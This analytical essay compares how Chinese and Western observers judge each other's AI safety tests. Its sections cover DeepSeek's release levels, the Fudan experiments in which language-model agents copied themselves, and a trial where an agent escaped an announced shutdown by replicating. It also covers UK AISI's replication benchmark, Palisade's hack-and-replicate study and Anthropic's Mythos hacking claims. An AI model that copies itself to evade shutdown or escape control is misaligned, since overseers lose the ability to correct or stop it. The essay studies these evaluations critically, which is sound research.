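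American researchers use Chinese material more, though they choose what suits their argument. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations relied on DeepSeek's admission of a three-to-six-month lag to argue that export controls were working. He had some justification, since a company gains little by understating its own product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.ai and xAI with sharing more about how they assess risks, but its reviewers found the disclosures of companies in both countries inadequate and their external reviews "far from independent". Researchers in the two countries have closer contact than officials do. Concordia and FAR.AI, an American safety organization, hosted a workshop in Shanghai in 2026 that contributed to the open-weight framework.

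The groups behind the Chinese results have ties to the state, but CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies too. Shanghai AI Lab depends on government support, and China has no separate public body with CAISI's role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government was unclear and that it did not appear set up to test models itself. State ties are a reason to doubt results that suit the state, but several of the Chinese results do not suit it. For example, *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank that found most coding models poorly protected against use in cyberattacks.

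The shortage of detail is a better reason. ChinAI notes that CAICT's tests found high risks in Chinese models but that most of the published results are anonymous. In July 2025, CAICT rated nine of 15 models medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", and it apparently rated the other two worse. Without knowing which two, foreign readers can't check the finding and customers can't avoid those models. Developers also publish few reports of their own. Z.ai, for example, did not report on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2.

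Concordia's report on V4 Pro avoids both faults by naming the model and the developer, and the foreign press took it seriously. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported both the gains and the weak safeguards. The Israeli news site Ynet found the warning notable because it came from a credible Chinese institute rather than a Western one or a rival government. But Ynet also expected the finding to hurt DeepSeek's sales abroad and thought more governments might blacklist the company. If foreigners believe Chinese test results only when the results are bad, and then use them as grounds for a ban, other Chinese developers have a reason not to commission tests.

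### Whether the tests affect releases

The strongest American doubt is whether these frameworks and results change what Chinese companies release. Concordia published its assessment of V4 Pro more than three months after DeepSeek released the weights, too late to influence that release. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that much of China's academic debate on AI governance had little effect on policy.

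Z.ai planned to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights under a license that lets almost anyone use them. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the state of the art. He evidently took Z.ai's claim seriously, though OpenAI also competes with open models, which gives it another reason to warn about them.

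The delay is weak evidence that Z.ai takes the risk seriously, because the company gave up little by waiting two weeks and claiming that a model is dangerously good at hacking brings publicity. The delay could do some good if the security partners used it to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The episode shows that a Chinese company can change its release schedule over a test result, but Z.ai has not shown that it would withhold weights permanently.

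Other companies have also begun using outside reviewers. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, review its Hy4 model, and that Concordia worked with Z.ai in September on the risks of Z.ai's open-weight models. Washington should find a review by a partly American firm easier to accept than one by a Chinese institute. Fangcun's chief executive argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. He is right that outsiders get more access to open-weight models, but that access also makes the dangers testers find harder to contain.

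In December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks, with a release rule for each of three levels. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* ("DeepSeek publishes document on controlling open-source AI risks") describes the levels and their rules.

| Level | Model's ability | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the comparison |
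| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; staged release considered |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis and proof of an adequate safety margin; otherwise no release |

This is much more specific than anything in the AIIA commitments, and L3 includes a promise to hold back, which those commitments lack. However, the levels depend on what other companies have released, not on how much harm a model could do. An L2 model drops to L1 as soon as a competitor releases a stronger one. A second dangerous model does add less risk when a better one is already available, but if every developer followed this rule, the level of danger treated as routine would rise with each release. DeepSeek also keeps the proof of a safety margin in its internal records,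 where outsiders cannot examine it.

The policy makes the dispute over how many months V4 Pro lags the American frontier newly important for safety. CAISI estimated that the model was well behind, while DeepSeek estimated that it was closer. Under the new rules, a developer that underestimates its next model's capabilities, or tests it with too little elicitation, could classify it as L2 when it belongs at L3. The developer could then release the weights without having to prove that the model is safely below a red line.

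## The Fudan University experiments on self-replication

In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two AI systems could make running copies of themselves without human help. One used Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and the other used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The four researchers, all at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that such copying could end in a population of AI systems that nobody controls. Western readers had to decide how seriously to take this warning from China. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab found that no model had crossed a red line.

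### What the first experiment showed

The researchers connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer and read the output. They told it to replicate itself and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if the system produced a copy that worked like the original, ran separately and stayed running. In ten trials each, Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five times. Neither model refused, which the researchers took as a sign that the developers had not trained the models to refuse.

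Ten trials per model can show that self-replication is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it happens. The American model's five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 81%, and the Chinese model's nine in ten with a rate of about 55% to nearly 100%. The experiment therefore can't show that the Chinese model was better at copying itself. Still, because the Chinese model succeeded more often in these trials, a team that wanted to make American models look uniquely dangerous is unlikely to have published the results.

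The test conditions made replication easier, because each system started in a folder that already held all its own files, on a computer powerful enough to run two copies. The team had first tried copying between two machines and reported that this worked, but for safety it ran the repeated trials on a single isolated machine. The 50% and 90% rates therefore describe only copying within one computer.

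The team also reported that a system could survive a shutdown by copying itself first. In that test, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and instructed the model to replicate, so the model did not come up with the plan. They described successful runs but gave no success rate.

The Fudan researchers chose open-weight models because a closed model can't easily make an independent copy of itself. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 could copy its own program, but the copy would still depend on OpenAI's servers and would stop if OpenAI switched them off.

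### Thirty-two models

In March 2025 the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models from American, Chinese and other developers, again with ten trials each. Each system now had to log in to a separate virtual computer and start its copy there, but the researchers supplied the login details. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, and the two highest success rates the paper names are both 70%. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

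The paper contains some careless inconsistencies, but none would change its main finding. It gives the small model's success rate as 10% on one page and 30% on another, and the number of successful systems as both 11 and nine.

A more important claim is that a system copied itself "without explicit instructions". The model read a notice that its owner was about to shut it down and replace it with a new version. It had been told to analyze the notice and try to keep the system running during the upgrade, and it did so by copying itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to replicate, but telling it to keep the system running is close to telling it to replicate. The paper describes only one such trial.

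The researchers also criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on related tasks and reported little risk. They thought the companies had probably failed to bring out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their methods for anyone to check. Western readers usually make this complaint about Chinese tests. The group said that its agent program was generic, with nothing designed for dangerous tasks, but its website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, advertises a "novel capability elicitation technique". The discrepancy matters because the companies could reasonably have missed a result that depended on a new technique, while getting the same result with an ordinary program would make their testing look weak.

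### How Western readers responded

News of the first paper spread quickly. Greg_Colbourn (2024) reposted its abstract about a day after it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) accepted the result without question. The headline of Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* called it "a milestone that has experts terrified", though the article warned that the study had not yet been peer reviewed and that others might not be able to reproduce it. AIwire (2025) gave the same warning. The warning was fair, but it would also apply to most AI evaluations, including CAISI's, which don't normally go through peer review.

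The most detailed criticism was a post on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*. It called the task "rather trivial" because it amounted to copying files and starting programs in about 30 steps, which language models were known to do well. It also pointed to the small number of trials and the missing success rates for the shutdown test, and noted that the systems had not met the evaluator METR's wider standard, under which a model must also earn money and use it to buy computing power. Yet the post concluded that the ability was now "plausibly proven", and called it especially worrying that neither model had refused.

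Some Western specialists accepted the claim outright. According to Fudan University's page, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French AI safety centre CeSIA, said that AI had "just crossed a red line". The page also says that the British prime minister's AI adviser expressed concern to the team, and that the team worked with DeepMind and Anthropic on the issue around the time of the Paris summit. These accounts come from the team itself, which had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones.

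None of these writers told readers to doubt the result because it came from China. They objected to the prepared environment, the narrow definition, the few trials and the lack of review. They were journalists and forum writers, though, and American officials may have privately given the paper less weight than an American one. Still, the public reaction in the West seems, if anything, too credulous.

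Academic ambition would be a more plausible motive for exaggeration than nationality. The website describes the work as the first self-replicating AI and the solution to an 80-year-old problem, with benefits for planetary exploration. The same page also describes it as a possible threat to humanity's existence.

### The British tests of separate abilities

UK AISI's *RepliBench* took a different approach in April 2025. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy to run on a new machine, and keeping it running there beyond human control. It tests them separately, through 20 groups of tasks. In one, the model has to open an account with a simulated cloud provider, and in another, it has to copy weights past security measures to a different server.

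UK AISI tested seven leading models. On 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Fudan's count of 11 models out of 32 is lenient in the same way. Every model failed the identity check that banks and similar businesses require. The models also struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch and to get past more realistic protection for the weights.

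UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded at them less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. UK AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions.

The high scores and the cautious judgement are compatible, because a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. UK AISI found that the leading models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but poorly at the later ones. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages, 40% at a third and 20% at the last. Its average success rate is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6%, if nobody tries to stop it.

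### Later experiments

The models in these tests are now old, and later ones have replicated under harder conditions. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported a test by researchers working with Palisade Research, the American group that ran the shutdown tests on o3. Unlike in Fudan's tests, the agents received no login details for the target computer and had to break into it before starting a copy there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and its successor Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. A small open-weight Qwen model also reached 33%, and a successful copy could go on to attack the next machine.

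Outsiders responded to the American study much as they had to the Chinese one. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the researchers had planted the security flaws themselves. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI escaping on its own.

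The press was less consistent about who had been first. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that the Palisade study was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, 17 months after Fudan had claimed the same thing. Palisade claimed only the first documented case "via hacking", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews may have dropped the qualification, and nothing in its article suggests that it rejected Fudan's claim because it came from China.

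Another team, including researchers from Toronto and Cambridge, has since built a working prototype of a computer virus that uses open-weight models to get into new machines and runs those models on the computers it infects, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*.

### Different findings from different definitions

Researchers at Fudan University said that AI could already replicate itself. A year later, UK AISI said that AI was unlikely to succeed at this in the real world. The two groups had tested different things, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

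| Test | What the model had to do | What the testers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a working copy on the same computer | All files, the computer and the order to replicate | Llama 5 of 10, Qwen 9 of 10 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Start a working copy on a separate virtual computer | All files, login details and the order to replicate | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once |
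| UK AISI, 2025 | Perform separate tasks needed for replication | Simulated banks, cloud providers and networks | Two models above 60% on 11 evaluations |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into another computer and start a working copy | Computers with planted flaws | 0–81%, depending on the model |

The definitions also differ in what counts as a copy. In the Palisade tests, the closed models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Fudan's definition requires a copy of the same system, so Opus 4.6's 81% would not count as self-replication. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses the term for tiny models in a sealed environment that produce slightly altered offspring.

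Fudan's red line was also easier to cross than the OpenAI threshold it cited. The first paper says that OpenAI regards "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. OpenAI's own wording, which the second paper quotes, requires a model to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". Neither Fudan study tested whether a system could earn money or survive outside the laboratory. The experiments support the claim that AI systems could copy themselves when told to and given the means, but "surpassed the red line" overstates that result.

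The objection about the prepared environment is weaker for open-weight models. One of the four abilities UK AISI lists is obtaining the model's own weights, which is a serious obstacle if a company guards them. Anyone can download the weights of Llama and Qwen, so Fudan made the task only slightly easier by leaving the files in the folder. Getting money, getting a new machine and staying undetected are still real obstacles.

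The two groups come closest to contradicting each other over whether models replicate without being asked. In its report, UK AISI defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, and says there is not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. The Fudan group had claimed such a case nine months earlier, in the upgrade test. Whether that case counts depends on how far the order to keep the system running implied an instruction to replicate, and a single trial can't settle that. Running the same test without the order would be more informative.

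Some Chinese testers have also disagreed with Fudan. Shanghai AI Lab rated most models green for self-replication, and Concordia AI found only a limited ability in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a far stronger model than those in Fudan's first study. Different definitions and test conditions could explain this disagreement, but a difference between Chinese and Western attitudes can't.

Outsiders can test the Fudan claim because the models were open-weight and the 2025 paper included the design of the agent program. UK AISI's results are harder to check in this respect because it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. However, nobody appears to have published an exact repetition of the Fudan trials. Western readers who believed the result did so mainly because models could already perform the steps involved. The Palisade study later made the result more credible by showing newer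 models doing something harder.

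## Chinese reactions to the claims about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at breaking into software that the company would not put it on general sale. Nobody in China could test this model, unlike those in the Fudan experiments. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, found few Chinese observers loudly doubting the claim, although they had an obvious reason to discount it. Anthropic supports export controls against China, and ChinaTalk reports that people there sometimes call its models "anti-China AI".

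### What Anthropic claimed and published

In its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Before any general release, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less risky model.

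The announcement named China among the states whose hackers threaten infrastructure, and called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. No Chinese company was among the named partners.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They claimed progress in finding flaws and in writing exploits that use them. To test exploit writing, they gave the model flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, whereas Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

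To find new flaws, the team put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to look for a vulnerability. It ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and then had another copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. Contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. But Anthropic sends its contractors the most serious reports first, so the figure may not hold for the thousands they had not checked.

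The team could describe few of the flaws, because over 99% remained unrepaired and the details would have helped attackers. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic hash of a document describing the flaw. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash or, in practice, write a second document that produces the same one. Once Anthropic releases the document, a reader in Beijing can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had exactly that text in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software, which meant August 20 for a flaw reported on April 7.

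A matching hash shows that Anthropic did not change the document after publishing the hash. It does not prove that the flaw is real, though a specialist who has the document can try the attack on an unpatched copy of the software. It also does not show how much human help the model had. If Anthropic failed to release a document by the deadline, the broken promise would be easy to see.

### The British test

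Anthropic let UK AISI test the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI later used on Kimi K3. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

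| Model | The Last Ones, completed attacks | Cooling Tower, completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Cooling Tower is a second range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Each version made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so two equally able models could easily have had three and six successes. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

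UK AISI concluded that the April version could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. As in the later test of Kimi K3, the test ranges had no defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

### Doubts in the West

The strongest doubts came from Western critics. The computer scientist Cal Newport (Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*) pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws. The score on a hacking benchmark had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he called solid incremental progress. He also drew on expert reactions collected by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, including one researcher's observation that the Firefox attack worked only with common security features switched off. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely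 discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. None of the Chinese commentators translated by ChinaTalk went that far.

Newport's most striking evidence was an experiment in which the security start-up AISLE showed eight cheap models a flaw that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight recognized it. A reader replied under the article, quoting AISLE's own report, that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint.

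Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and one is faulty. Two models each recognize the faulty function 90% of the time when they see it, but the first also raises false alarms on 5% of the sound functions and the second on 0.1%. If they search the whole program, the first produces about 500 false alarms and the second about 10. A test that shows them only the faulty function gives them the same score.

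Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found the sceptics partly right. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Some critics saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an earlier version, or on benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

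Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for much more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch thought the model's advantage here probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

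### The Chinese response from April to August

The first Chinese commentators mostly assumed the model had the claimed ability and asked what Anthropic would do with it. GeekPark, a publication for entrepreneurs, ran an article defending the decision to withhold the model, but the article added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged the danger correctly. GeekPark's subsidiary Founder Park was more cynical and imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that feared being hacked, then deciding which to protect first by how much they paid and how well their values matched Anthropic's. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic was genuinely worried about safety and also wanted to control prices.

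Founder Park's suspicion of Anthropic's commercial motives gave it no reason to doubt the test results, because a company can sell protection from a model's hacking ability only if customers think the ability is real.

Security specialists were more alarmed. One researcher told the technology outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical post was entirely true, half the people in internet security should "jump into a river". He later explained that he was exaggerating, but he thought such models would let unskilled people carry out serious attacks. He approved of giving large companies access first.

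China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC stated as fact that Mythos had found many serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use. They complained that Anthropic's partners could fix their systems early while Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves. This complaint is only partly true of open-source software, because Chinese users can also install a fix once the maintainers publish it. Until then, they are exposed to flaws they don't know about.

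By May, people who follow U.S.-China relations had joined the argument. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested that Mythos was an important reason AI had returned to the agenda of the two countries' leaders. Its author, who takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, hedged the claims about the model's ability with "reportedly" and "may". He was more definite about the company's conduct, which he said "says a lot", and compared its handling of Mythos to the handling of sensitive military technology.

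### Washington cuts off foreign access

On June 9, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a less powerful version, Fable 5, both covered in the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Within weeks, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Fable 5 to every destination and to all foreign nationals, citing national security, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* and Gartner's *第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务* ("First take: Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5"; Zhao, Chen and Yu, 2026) say the order covered both models.

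The order changed little for Chinese users because Anthropic already did not officially offer Claude in China. But it showed them that the US government was willing to hurt an American company's foreign sales, even in allied countries, over a model weaker than Mythos. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that American officials believed the danger was real. The same government had banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's products and was fighting the company in court, so hostility may have made the order easier to give.

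The Gartner analysts treated the order as a supply problem and advised Chinese companies not to depend on a single model. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, saw it as a strategic problem and warned on June 24 of "one-way transparency" if Americans could use such models to search Chinese software for flaws and China had nothing comparable. Reuters also reported that Chinese state media had described Mythos as having "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities".

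Zhou is a member of China's top political advisory body, but he was also launching his company's new tool, Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos". He said that it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify this. A Chinese substitute is worth more if Mythos sounds frightening, so Zhou had as much reason as Anthropic to exaggerate Mythos's power.

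There is less evidence of how Chinese officials reacted. In August, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* reproduces the opening of that report. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, officials were also preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Sanctions would barely hurt Anthropic because it does no business in China.

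### What could have persuaded a rival

It is unclear how costly a signal Anthropic sent by withholding the model. The only cost with a published figure was the $100 million in free use. Founder Park put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion, so this was little more than one day's revenue, and providing the free use would have cost Anthropic less than the list price. Anthropic probably lost much more in sales, but nobody outside the company knows how much, and nine weeks later it had a weaker version to sell.

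Anthropic also gained publicity and close ties to some of the world's largest companies. It may have been short of computing power. GeekPark noted that Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement, and a company that can't serve its existing customers gives up less by keeping an expensive new model off the market.

In the first section's illustration, a trusted tester's alarm raised a reader's belief that a model was dangerous from 20% to 69%. Suppose a company would withhold 90% of dangerous models, but also 40% of harmless ones, either for publicity or because it lacked computing power. Its decision to withhold a model would then raise the same reader's belief from 20% to only 36%.

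At least one close observer, writing in Geopolitechs, was convinced more by Anthropic's conduct than by its test results. Z.ai later copied part of that conduct when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai may have been persuaded by Anthropic's example, or may only have noticed how much attention it attracted.

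The repaired flaws were stronger evidence than the lost sales, because Chinese specialists could check them without Anthropic's permission. OpenBSD is open-source, so anyone can read the repair and try the attack on an old version. This confirms that the flaw was real and had gone unnoticed for 27 years, but not that Mythos Preview found it unaided or that a cheaper model would have missed it. The IDC analysts based their warning on the flaws, though they did not say whether they had checked any.

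Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asked the boards of companies running critical infrastructure to reassess the threat from AI, and Geopolitechs cited this as a sign of how seriously other governments took Mythos. Several of the worried governments may have been reacting to the same Anthropic announcement, so their reactions should not be counted as separate confirmations.

UK AISI's independent test should in principle have been the most persuasive evidence, but neither Geopolitechs nor any of the Chinese commentators in ChinaTalk's collection mentioned it. Some probably wrote before the results came out, and others may not have regarded a British agency as neutral.

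Chinese programmers' own experience may have mattered more than any of this. ChinaTalk describes them as fans of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, despite the official ban. Those who had watched earlier Claude models get better at programming could judge for themselves whether another large improvement was plausible. This is an inference, and none of the commentators gave it as a reason.

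### Belief or prudence

Chinese officials could have worried about Mythos even if they thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating. Suppose that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost China 20 times as much as the precautions that would prevent it. Those precautions would be worth taking if the chance of such an attack were above 5%.

Beijing's view of American hacking makes this explanation more plausible. Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear* reports that in late August a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of attacking China's national time service and of preparing for large-scale destructive operations. He did not mention Mythos, but a government that already expects American cyberattacks needs little proof to worry about a new tool for them.

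The officials' reported worry doesn't show whether they believed the claims about Mythos, because cautious officials would worry even if they weren't convinced. They could also have been bargaining. Bloomberg received the anonymous accounts a few weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when officials who wanted access to American models, or concessions in return for going without them, had a reason to sound alarmed.

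Chinese companies' behavior is harder to explain by prudence alone. Zhou sold his tool as equivalent to Mythos, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 by comparing its benchmark score with that of Mythos 5. Neither comparison would have impressed customers who thought Anthropic had made up its results. So the claim was widely believed in China's technology industry, though the evidence about the government shows only that officials did not dismiss it.

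### The claim that China had matched Anthropic

In late June 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an article headlined "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". The article's first sentence, quoted in Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions*, made the narrower claim that Chinese systems had matched Mythos "in some cybersecurity scenarios".

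The evidence was about finding software flaws. Semgrep, a security company, had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests. Researchers also found that, with extra prompting, both models could match Mythos at finding bugs. The Journal also cited 360's claim about Tulongfeng, which was supported only by the company's own statement.

The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. A New York Post story, republished by ChinaTechNews as *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), kept the qualification in its text but dropped it from the headline. Mint attributed the claim of parity to Z.ai, although its article cited only the Journal and Semgrep's tests. Readers who already suspected Chinese companies of boasting could have blamed Z.ai for an exaggeration that began with an American headline.

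The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*) accepted that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in some scenarios, but said that these were "the easy ones". Many models can recognize a flaw if somebody points them to the right part of the code. He argued that Mythos stood out because it could search whole programs unaided and combine several unrelated flaws into a working attack. He saw no reason to believe 360's claim either.

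Mowshowitz ran no test of his own, but the joint American and British tests in July supported his view on exploits. GLM-5.2 scored less than a third as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Journal's narrower claim about finding flaws is easier to defend, because Epoch doubts how far ahead Mythos was at finding them.

Like AISLE's result, the Journal's evidence showed that cheaper models could recognize flaws with help. Newport had used AISLE's result to argue that an American company was exaggerating its lead, while the Journal presented its own as evidence that China had caught up. Neither result showed how good the cheaper models would be at searching a whole program without help.

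Z.ai's own comparison in August, which put GLM-5.3 just ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym, has a related weakness. The benchmark gives the model a description of a known flaw in a program, and the model has to make the program crash, so it doesn't test whether a model can find flaws by itself. Epoch also suspects that the leading models have reached the highest score that CyberGym's unclear instructions allow. If so, two models with very different abilities could get almost the same score.

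Zhou claimed less than the American headline suggested. On the day he launched Tulongfeng, he said that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind in basic capability and that his company made up the difference with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools.

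## Secret evidence and classified testing

Chinese specialists could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos because some of the flaws the model found were public, along with the fixes. Governments usually reveal less about their most serious tests, which measure whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. They often classify the questions, the results or both, so a foreign government gets a conclusion without the evidence for it, or no conclusion.

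### Why governments classify these tests

Test questions can themselves be dangerous. To find out whether a model can correct an error in a bomb design, a tester has to write down the error and know the right answer. A large set of such questions with an answer key would help anyone trying to build the bomb. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it. In biology, scientists have published most of the underlying knowledge, but a list of the steps experts consider hardest would still save an amateur time.

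Evaluation results are sensitive because they expose weaknesses. If a model breaks into a type of controller that power stations use, attackers who read the report will know where to look for the flaw, and the danger lasts until the owners fix it. Attackers could also learn from a report which model will explain how to grow a pathogen and which jailbreak reliably gets it to do so.

Disclosing a test method can reveal what a state is able to detect. A practice network that closely copied a foreign military's computers would show that the state running the test had detailed knowledge of them. A developer who knew how American testers look for hidden behavior could also train a model to pass those checks.

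Secrecy also makes flawed tests harder to detect. Outsiders cannot tell whether a classified evaluation was careful or used a tiny token budget, so they cannot criticize its set-up as Brand and Lambert criticized CAISI's test of V4 Pro.

### Who runs them

In May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release, including in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, but it did not name the models or give any results in the announcement. Experts from other agencies take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health.

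By the same date, CAISI had published scores for Chinese models in three separate reports. Commercial confidentiality explains much of this difference, since an unreleased model is a trade secret. But a reader in Beijing who relies on CAISI's publications will learn more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

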